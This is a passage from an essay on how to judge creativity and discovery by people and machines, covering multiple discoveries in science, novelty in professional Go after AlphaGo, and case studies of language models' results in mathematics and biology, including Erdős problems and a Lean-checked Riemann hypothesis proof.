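| People who reach for the same apple | Apples predicted | Discoveries in Merton's data |
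|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | unknown |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The fit is close except in the last row, but it supports Ogburn and Thomas only in part. If discoveries were inevitable, no ripe apples would be left on the tree, but 368 remain in Price's model. Of the 632 that are found, 368, or 58 per cent, have a single finder. Multiple discoveries can therefore be common even when each discovery depends a good deal on luck. The fit could also be partly a coincidence, because Merton's list was a collection of known cases and not a random sample.

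In Price's model, all 1,000 people reach an apple, but a historian who counts each discovery once will record only 632 successes. If real science works similarly, people are capable of breakthroughs about 1.6 times as often as the recorded base rate suggests.

Simultaneous discoverers have not always found the same thing, however. Four Europeans announced the conservation of energy between 1842 and 1847, and Kuhn counted twelve people who grasped an essential part of it around that time. He argued that they were saying different things, which only later physicists saw as one principle. Similarly, Lorentz and Poincaré had the equations of special relativity, which suggests that physics would have had the theory within a few years without Einstein, though perhaps in a less clear form. For breakthroughs like these, one person's contribution may be to make the discovery some years earlier, while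 the state of the field ensures that somebody will make it.

### New moves in professional Go

Go offers a better record of novelty than science does. Archives contain the complete moves of professional games, so anyone can check whether a sequence had appeared before, and modern programs can evaluate each move. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It looked at the first 60 moves of each game because players seem to have learned most from AI there.

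For every move a professional played, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The quality of the professional's move is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo's choice gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gives 52, the professional's move scores 97.

They measure a game's novelty by how soon it departs from every earlier game in the archive. If the first nine moves have occurred in that order before but the first ten have not, move 10 is the novel move. The score is 60 minus the novel move's number, so this game scores 50.

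The quality of human Go play hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2017. Novelty rose at the same time. New sequences should become harder to find as the archive of recorded games grows, and for decades players did depart from earlier games later in play, but after AlphaGo they suddenly began to do so sooner.

For most of the period, until AlphaGo, professionals' novel moves were slightly worse than other moves, scoring 0.61 points lower on average after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the gap was only about 0.09 points, because novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60.

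Shin and colleagues considered whether the players had just memorised the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before by that stage. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the archive, as though someone had played them just before AlphaGo's match, and the rise in novelty hardly changed. Memory alone cannot explain these results, but a player could still have tested their own idea on a program at home before using it in a tournament.

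Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, give more reason to think that practice with programs mattered. They compared 750,990 professional moves from before and after February 2017, when the first strong program became publicly available. Before then, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the loss was about 30 per cent smaller, mainly because players made fewer and less serious mistakes. Young players, who took up the programs more readily, improved most.

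Novel moves are common in the Go archive. More than half of them come before move 10, so a professional plays one in nearly every game, usually to no effect. Lasting new ideas are much rarer, but people had them before AlphaGo. In 1933 Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru began the Shin Fuseki movement, which gave up the habit of starting in particular parts of the corners and put more weight on the centre. That October, aged 19, Go Seigen played Honinbo Shusai, the most senior player in Japan, and placed his third stone on the exact centre of the board. He lost the game by two points after several months of play, but professionals adopted many of the movement's ideas.

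Shin and colleagues' data begin in 1950, so they don't cover this episode. Their flat line up to 2016 shows only that changes in style after 1950 did little to raise the average quality of the opening, not that Go players never innovate. The one small exception is that the first ten moves seem to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse again. Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals may have found better openings in those years and abandoned them, because nobody could yet tell how good they were.

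## What the rarity implies for testing machines

If winning a science Nobel is the standard, only about one researcher in 83,000 meets it in a career. Nobody concludes that the others cannot do creative work, so it seems unfair to conclude that a machine cannot just because it has never made a breakthrough. Even people with the evidence in front of them usually miss a discovery. Millions had seen maps of the Atlantic before Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that South America and Africa had once formed a single landmass.

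The argument works for one machine that does one researcher's job. Nearly every capable candidate fails a test this hard, so failing it is only weak evidence that a candidate is incapable. But a language model is trained on more text than any researcher could read, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once. Some critics therefore compare it with a whole profession, whose members together make breakthroughs every year.

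### Dwarkesh Patel's question

Dwarkesh Patel raised this point in his August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, asking Amodei why models that had memorised nearly everything people had written hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and so find a cure.

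Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the models already knew enough, particularly for biology, where knowing many facts matters more than in physics, but were not yet skilled enough to put the facts together. He admitted he couldn't really explain why their advantage in knowledge had not made up for this. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". Cowen was less sure by the time of *Dwarkesh's Question* (Marginal Revolution, February 2025), and Patel had told him nobody had given a good answer.

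Two months later Patel raised the question again in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Alexander answered that people can't do this either. "Happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps" all come from an old word for luck, but people who know all four words rarely notice the connection until somebody tells them. Patel replied that some people do make such links. The anthropologist David Anthony saw that languages from Europe to India share words for wheels and carts, and inferred that they descend from the language of one group of people. Genetic evidence supported him about a decade later. Alexander answered that Anthony had thought about the subject for years, and that discovery depends on good hunches and some luck as well as knowledge.

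Some arithmetic supports Alexander. A person who knows a million facts could combine them into about 500 billion pairs, and checking one pair a second would take about 16,000 years. A model that knows a thousand times as many facts has a million times as many pairs. Knowing more adds possible discoveries, but it also adds an enormous number of dead ends. Patel's moderately intelligent person would therefore need an unusually good sense of where to look. Running many copies of a model is a different advantage, because 16,000 copies working at the same rate could check the person's 500 billion pairs in about a year.

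Kokotajlo doubted that anyone had seriously tried to build or train a system to do this, although Patel thought Google DeepMind had. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern proposed a simple design. A program picks two stored ideas at random and prompts a model to find an interesting link between them. A second model evaluates the result, and the program saves the good links to combine with other ideas later. Gwern guessed that this might cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight. He accepted that breakthroughs are extremely rare, but thought at least a few examples should have appeared, because tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since November 2022.

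### The argument over novel insights

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth wrote on LessWrong that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". The researcher Abram Demski asked other members for counterexamples and repeated a rumour about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis, asked a model for help and got a suggestion that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it had come from the internet, but he searched and could not find it.

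Other members suggested Google's AI co-scientist, which had produced five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria. One matched a result that a laboratory had obtained but not yet published. A sceptic objected that if the answer is already known, one of several guesses is likely to sound like it. The force of this objection depends on the chance that a single guess would match. If that chance is 10 per cent, at least one of five guesses will match 41 per cent of the time, but if it is 1 per cent, only 5 per cent of the time. Nobody had estimated the chance beforehand. Another member found that the laboratory had published a related finding and given it to the system.

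In a third example, a mathematics paper, models had suggested a conjecture and a more elegant proof than the authors' own. The authors had picked that proof out of many bad ones, and Wyeth noted that they had already proved the result. One member replied that mathematicians also reject most of their own half-formed ideas, so a model that supplies the ideas does part of what people call having an insight.

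When somebody complained that "any example can be argued against", Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. Models have since met that condition many times. Quanta Magazine dates the first historically significant proof by an AI model to May 2026, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in one day that October. Some of the argument has moved to a new criterion. After GPT-5.4 Pro proved a 1966 conjecture, members of the forum discussed whether the proof was "original" or only "clever".

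The facts behind Patel's question have therefore changed, at least in mathematics. People can still ask it about paradigm shifts and about sciences where models have found less, so it matters how much a lack of breakthroughs would show.

### How much a lack of breakthroughs shows

Suppose capable workers make breakthroughs at an average rate of r per year. If each year of work has the same small chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that n worker-years produce no breakthrough is:

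P(none) = e^(−rn)

The table uses two rates. One in 100,000 is only an illustration, and one in a million is close to the rough human rate for Nobel-level discoveries.

| Worker-years, n | Chance of none if r is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of none if r is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | practically zero | 0.005% |

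At the higher rate, capable workers would probably make no breakthrough in 10,000 years of work, but would almost certainly make at least one in a million years. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a machine is as good as these workers and that it can never make a breakthrough. If the machine makes none in 10,000 years of work, they should lower the probability that it is as good as the workers only from 50 to 47.5 per cent. After a million years without one, they should lower it to less than 0.01 per cent. A single real breakthrough would rule out the possibility that the machine can never make one, however few years it had worked.

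The two sides can therefore both reason correctly and still disagree, because one assumes a small n and the other a large one. The same formula weakens one of Gwern's arguments. He suspects that models lack insight partly because they cannot form new memories, and says he knows of no person with that kind of amnesia who produced a major novelty. But so few people with it can have worked as researchers that we would expect no breakthroughs from them even if memory made no difference.

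The formula also covers every breakthrough, but people can count only those that somebody reports and credits to the machine. If a fraction f of breakthroughs are reported and credited, the exponent becomes −frn. If f is one in ten, there is a 37 per cent chance of hearing about none in a million years at the higher rate. A low f is plausible for modest insights, since a user who gets a good idea from a chatbot has little reason to mention where it came from. The chemist in Demski's rumour, for example, could have finished his synthesis without telling anyone about the machine's help.

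### What counts as a machine's worker-year

Whether tens of millions of users are enough to expect a breakthrough depends on what they use the model for. Suppose ten million people use a model for one hour a week, fifty weeks a year. At 2,000 hours to a working year, that is 250,000 worker-years annually. With r at one in 100,000, the chance of a year without a breakthrough is about 8 per cent. But people spend most of those hours on essays, spreadsheets and problems with known answers. If one hour in a hundred goes to an open research question, the total is only 2,500 worker-years, and the chance of no breakthrough is more than 97 per cent.

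The user's time may also be the wrong thing to count. A model can write in a minute what would take its user an hour, so counting its output would give a much larger total. But 2,000 separate one-hour conversations do not equal a year of research if the model starts each one with no memory of the last. Each year of Perutz's long study of haemoglobin built on the one before. A count of worker-years is most convincing when the machine works on one problem for long periods and keeps its notes.

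### Why attempts are not independent

The members of a profession also differ from each other. They studied with different teachers, read different books and hold different mistaken beliefs, so one may succeed where another fails. A million copies of a model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Patel argued that although people said Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers, ten Napoleons would not have been worth 400,000. Kokotajlo accepted that running more minds in parallel brings steeply diminishing returns.

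A small change to the formula shows why this matters. Let q be the chance that some shared obstacle stops every copy, such as a lack of laboratory access or training that never rewarded this kind of work. Then:

P(none) = q + (1 − q) × e^(−rn)

If q is 20 per cent, the chance of no breakthrough is at least 20 per cent, however many copies run. So even a million worker-years without success would not show that the model could never make a breakthrough, because it might only need different tools or training.

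The best data on repeated attempts come from Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They gave AI models 68 open conjectures, mostly questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and later had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra try many of them again. It settled one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in some attempts. It made 172 attempts on 56 others and settled none.

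Some of this clustering arises because certain problems are harder for everyone. But the successful attempts also repeated arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six solutions to the first problem contained only three distinct arguments. People duplicate each other's discoveries too, as Merton's list of multiples shows, but usually without choosing to. Someone who runs a model a hundred times on one problem should not count the runs as a hundred different researchers.

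### Choosing the measures after they succeeded

Move 37 and AlphaFold became measures of machine creativity because they had succeeded. AlphaGo made several hundred moves in Seoul, and people remember the most striking one. AlphaFold 2's score at CASP was not selected this way, since the organisers fixed the proteins and the scoring in advance. But people chose AlphaFold itself as an example from all the attempts to use AI in science, most of which never became famous.

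Einstein and Kekulé are also exceptional cases, drawn from everyone who ever worked in physics or chemistry. Comparing an ordinary chatbot conversation with special relativity sets a machine's average against humanity's best, and comparing move 37 with an ordinary professional move makes the opposite mistake. Both comparisons should also account for the number of tries. An event with a one-in-10,000 chance on each try has a 1 per cent chance of happening at least once in 100 tries, but a 63 per cent chance in 10,000.

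Failures are harder to count than successes because few people publish them. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a company whose model makes no progress on an open problem has little incentive to say so, and that such news rarely spreads. He praised two researchers, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, for keeping a public record of attempts on Erdős problems, which showed a success rate of only one or two per cent. With more than 600 problems open, that rate would still produce six to twelve solutions, enough for regular headlines. In August, OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten major problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that they had tried others without success, but Brown did not say how many.

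Surprise is also hard to test for because it fades as experts learn from the machine, as Go professionals have since 2016. A test that requires surprise therefore becomes harder each time a machine passes it. Testers can solve this by recording expectations before anyone sees the answer. The imitation policy's one-in-ten-thousand figure for move 37 happened to provide such a record.

### What a fair comparison would record

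In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao restates the claim that AI can do research in terms that leave the details unspecified: some tools will accomplish some tasks, at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. Two people can disagree for years about whether this is true if they assume different details. He complains that announcements often omit the number of attempts, the computing used, the amount of human help and how close the answer was to earlier literature.

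*FrontierMath Erdős* comes closest to filling in all of these. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there. Solving any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had done it. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. It could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers but not the internet. The answers were checked with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

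Fixing the rules in advance affected GPT-6 Astra's score. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom accidentally gave it nearly twice the intended budget. In that run it also disproved a 1931 conjecture of Erdős, but this cost $405, so they left it out of the score. With the extra attempts, the total rises to five. The model's score could therefore be two, three or five, and the cost per solution ranges from roughly $10,000 in the benchmark to more than $44,000 when all the attempts are included.

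The repeated attempts also make the other models' scores of zero better evidence of a real difference than the small number of successes suggests. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures every time it tried, so an equally good model would very probably have settled at least one of them. If each conjecture had instead offered the same 2-in-68 chance, such a model would have scored zero 13 per cent of the time.

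*We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (RAND, 2025) raises the concern that models may score well because they trained on the test questions. Using open problems guards against this, because no model can have memorised a solution that nobody had found. However, it also makes it impossible to compare the models with people, whose score is zero by design because the list leaves out every problem they have already solved. A fair comparison would need a human group working on the same new problems, with a similar budget and with their failures recorded. Even setting an equal budget would be difficult, because three hundred dollars would buy only a few hours of a mathematician's time.

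Proof checkers cannot measure a result's importance, and most sciences have no equivalent tool. First Proof, a project that Tao describes, used human judges instead. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had recently solved but never posted online, and experts refereed the answers of four AI systems for correctness and clarity. Seven problems received at least one passing answer. Because people had already solved these problems, failure on them was more informative than failure to make a breakthrough would have been.

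*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a much harder test proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. A program would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. Srinivasa Ramanujan made the conjecture in 1916, and Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s using theories that other mathematicians had spent decades developing. The criterion is clear, and meeting it would be impressive. But hardly any mathematician could have met it, so a program's failure would reveal very little.

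Researchers who want to learn from failures as well as successes need to test machines on results that capable people achieve every few years. But a machine's success rate on such results may not predict whether it will make breakthroughs. Simonton's equal-odds rule suggests that people who produce more work have more big successes, but nobody has established this for machines. In January 2026 Tao found that the Erdős problems AI had solved were overwhelmingly among the easy ones, and the first historically significant proof came four months later. That sequence fits the rule, though improvements in the models explain it at least as well.

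## Whether language models make discoveries of the same kind

Since 2025, language models have helped produce results in mathematics, computer science and biology that people compare with move 37. Sutton's claim that imitation alone cannot lead to discovery is consistent with these results, because in most cases something besides the model tested its output. The cases can be compared by who posed the problem, who or what judged the answer, how much people helped, and whether experts thought the approach differed from their own.

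### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The result that Hassabis called a Move 37 moment is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. One can treat a 4-by-4 matrix as a 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are smaller matrices, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. In May 2025 DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which can involve the square root of −1.

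Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the method also works on the blocks of a larger matrix, and on the blocks of those blocks. If a method multiplies k-by-k matrices with m multiplications, the work for n-by-n matrices grows in proportion to:

n^(log m / log k)

The exponent is 3 for the school method, about 2.807 for Strassen's and about 2.792 for AlphaEvolve's. Theorists already had methods with exponents below 2.38, but those save work only on matrices too large for any real computer.

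AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini, Google's language model, to alter a program. It runs the altered program, scores the result, and makes further changes to the best programs. Here the program was a search that began with random coefficients and adjusted them until they described a valid way to multiply matrices. An exact calculation can confirm that a method found this way works. DeepMind's researchers chose the problem and wrote both a standard version of the search and the code that scored it. AlphaEvolve improved the search through 15 successive changes, to things such as the starting values and how it measured errors, all of which an engineer would recognise as ordinary adjustments.

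The use of complex numbers was less expected. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind program for the same problem, had considered only small whole numbers as coefficients, so people seemed to have been searching among the wrong coefficients. But a few weeks later Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method that also takes 48 multiplications, needs no complex numbers and works in any number system that allows halving.

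The record also holds only among methods that do not assume a × b equals b × a. In 1970 Abraham Waksman showed how to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers with only 46 multiplications, but his method makes this assumption. It is true of numbers, including complex ones, but not of matrices, so the method fails when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix and cannot speed up the multiplication of large matrices in the same way. AlphaEvolve's method does not have this limitation. It is a real but modest advance on a problem that experts had studied for 56 years.

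### From Erdős problems to 377 results in a day

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. This was useful, since some of the papers were obscure, but it was not a mathematical discovery.

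Better results followed within months. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

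On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger set of results in 722 papers, all written by a single unreleased model. A person edited only one of them. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, the papers solve 377 open questions from nearly every branch of mathematics. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service that anyone can buy. Proof checkers had verified about half of the results and found no errors by the model, although in a handful of cases they exposed mistakes in earlier papers by people.

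The model tried roughly 4,000 problems and solved 377, or about 9 per cent. This is a much higher rate than GPT-6 Astra's 2 in 68 on Adamczewski and Bloom's list, but the two sets of problems may differ greatly in difficulty. Most of the 377 results needed very little human help, which makes it hard to argue that people supplied the ideas.

It is less clear whether the proofs contain surprising ideas, because people have not had time to read most of them. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin told Quanta that mathematicians would study the new content and see how they could use it, and that there was no hurry. Terence Tao was more worried. People who prove a theorem usually learn techniques on the way and teach them to others, but he argued that companies were now harvesting solutions in a way that left whole fields "much less fertile" than before.

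A month earlier, Tao had illustrated how this could happen with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down within a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. Engineers already simulate fluids well without knowing the answer, so Tao (2026) thought the problem was valuable mainly for the mathematics it could lead to. A solution that came mostly from AI might end the search without producing that mathematics.

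Five days later OpenAI announced a solution, reached using 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a rival proof, called OpenAI's solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". He compared it to Deep Blue, which won mainly by calculating faster, rather than to AlphaGo.

In November, Buckmaster and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove a stronger version, which shows that a fluid can break down in this way even when no outside force acts on it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says their strategy was one of those that experts had expected. They first computed an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved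 that an exact solution lies close to it. This strategy was much less surprising than move 37, although the result is far more important.

### Two hypotheses about speed

On 5 October 2026, the day before OpenAI's release, the theoretical computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The paper refutes two assumptions that researchers in their field had relied on for decades.

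3SUM is the problem of finding out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best methods took a number of steps roughly proportional to n² for a list of n numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no method could bring the exponent below 2. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the APSP hypothesis held that no method could bring the exponent below 3. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

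These improvements have almost no practical use. For a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new method would save less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if each step were as quick as before. But researchers had used the hypotheses as evidence that many other problems cannot be solved much faster than they are now. They would show, for example, that a faster method for a geometry problem would also give a faster method for 3SUM, and conclude that the geometry problem was probably as hard as it looked. A faster method for 3SUM now exists, so this argument no longer supports that conclusion.

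An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. Two leading experts, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, understood the argument well enough to simplify and strengthen it. People had posed the problem and helped finish the work, but the central result came from the model and contradicted what most of the field assumed.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a formula that predicts roughly how many primes there are up to any number n, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than the square root of n. Up to a trillion, there are about 38 billion primes. The hypothesis limits the error there to roughly a million, and the actual error is only about 38,000. The hypothesis itself is that the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, called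 the critical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

Models approached the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in stages. In August 2026 staff at Anthropic asked Claude to try to resolve it. Claude failed, but proved something new about the zeros as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called this result the first major advance by AI on the distribution of primes, but said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. In October one of OpenAI's papers proved that no zero lies more than 3/8 away from the critical line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says this weaker result had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have.

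On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, and of a more general version, that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof checker that Adamczewski and Bloom also used. Alpöge published no version for human readers. He first said the written argument was more than 250,000 pages long, a figure many people repeated, but later said this was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the true length is about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary.

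#### How people checked it

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four things that people should check in any AI-generated Lean proof: that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and not an altered version, and that the proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers checked all four within a day.

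The first check was easy, because experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis and put it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools showed that his theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement. For the last check, volunteers ran the exported proof through several proof checkers written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers concluded that the proof was correct.

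No human referee could have checked the proof so thoroughly in a day. Aaronson observes that nobody has yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one have failed. Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent more than a decade on a proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and colleagues released his unfinished 940-page draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft about eight hours later, although a specialist had been reading it for months.

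However, a Lean certificate covers only the Lean code. Torres also describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who studies the written argument may be studying something that nobody has checked. Alpöge's proof has no written version, so there can be no such mismatch, but people also have much less to learn from.

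#### How much Alpöge contributed

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) objects to the idea that AI solved the problem alone. He says that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months, and argues that current AI could not have done it without him.

Alpöge's account supports the first part of this. In a statement quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had a plan to combine two quite different ideas, which he and Claude had tried in a simplified setting. He says he then guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with an OpenAI result of 6 October and ends on 16 November, so another company's model had provided a starting point.

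Marcus's claim that AI could not have managed alone is harder to assess. Claude's failure in August is some evidence for it, but that was an earlier attempt, and nobody has reported how the newer model does on the problem without an expert. OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt each, so models can sometimes succeed without such guidance. For the Riemann hypothesis, the fairest description is that a person chose the direction and the model did most of the later work, including steps the person had not foreseen.

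#### An argument borrowed from polynomials

The most surprising of those steps comes from an old analogy. Mathematicians have a parallel version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, systems in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. André Weil proved it in the 1940s, and around 1970 Sergei Stepanov found a simpler argument for it. Stepanov needed to show that certain equations have few solutions. He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so several times over, in the way that (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros if one counts a triple zero as three. If it has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N solutions, then:

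N ≤ d / m

The argument is powerful because raising the multiplicity lowers the limit on the number of solutions. With degree 1,000 and multiplicity 10, for example, there can be at most 100.

Mathematicians find the multiplicity of a zero by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so people did not know how to carry the argument over to the original problem. Claude's proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift in the chain corresponds to one more repetition of a zero. For the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

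Alpöge says this one line will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" Go professionals similarly saw move 37 first as a mistake and later as an option that a strong player ought to see. But Alpöge works for Anthropic and helped to find the proof, so he is not a neutral judge of how surprising it is.

Other mathematicians have only begun to follow the argument. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern developments in two large areas, the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Marcus doubts that the proof is technically innovative, since nobody has yet drawn a general lesson from it. But the proof is long and new, which is enough to explain why nobody has done so after two days. Williams recalls Tao saying in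 March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that people had thought unrelated. Alpöge's description fits the second, which in Boden's terms would be combinational creativity of a very high order.

Most of the public surprise was about how early the proof came. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. When a forecaster asked Claude itself for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05 per cent. This surprise shows that people had underestimated the models, but not that the proof contained an unusual idea, because an equally early proof without one would have been just as surprising.

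The Riemann hypothesis avoids one weakness of move 37 as a measure of creativity, because it was the problem people had most often named in advance. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that with earlier results one could still ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

### Hypotheses about bacteria

Biologists cannot test a hypothesis by running it, as programmers can with code. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. One of its first users was José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London who studies how bacteria spread genes, including those for antibiotic resistance.

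Penadés's laboratory studied certain pieces of DNA that travel from one bacterium to another. Each piece builds its own protein shell, but to enter a new cell it also needs a tail, which it takes from a virus that infects bacteria. A tail normally fits only a few kinds of bacteria, so the team wanted to know why the same pieces of DNA turn up in many different species. After years of experiments, they had found that the shells can use tails from several different viruses, which lets the DNA enter different species, but they had not published this. Penadés gave the co-scientist a short description of the puzzle, and two days later it ranked the same explanation first among five. He was so startled that he wrote to Google to ask whether the company had access to his computer.

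The dispute is about how much the co-scientist had to work out for itself. It had the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. It still had to infer that the tails could come from the viruses of different species, but this was a short step. Penadés told New Scientist that all the elements had already been published in separate places and that the system had put them together. The result is therefore combinational in Boden's sense, and only psychologically new because the laboratory had reached it first. The co-scientist followed the same route as the experts, with much less effort.

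Google also reported that the co-scientist had suggested drugs for liver fibrosis, scarring of the liver. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, replied that all of them were already well known to act against fibrosis.

One of the other four hypotheses about bacteria may be a better test than the one that became famous. Penadés said his team had never thought of this hypothesis and had begun to investigate it. If it holds up, it will be historically new, and nobody can object that the prompt contained the answer.

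On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system. This claim went further because no laboratory already had the answer. The agents did most of the work without human help, but biologists disagreed about whether it amounted to a discovery. Harrington objected that the real discovery is what a cluster of genes does, which is also why the claim is hard to judge. A computer can confirm that the genes sit together in a genome, but only experiments can show what their products do in a cell, and biology has no equivalent of Lean that could settle the matter in a day.

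### What 6,749 scientists thought of models' ideas

When experiments are slow, researchers can instead ask experts which ideas look promising. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose hypotheses to explain puzzles from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then invited the preprints' authors to judge the hypotheses. The 6,749 scientists who took part supplied 25,139 sets of ratings, which covered how novel, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and how willing the scientist would be to pursue it.

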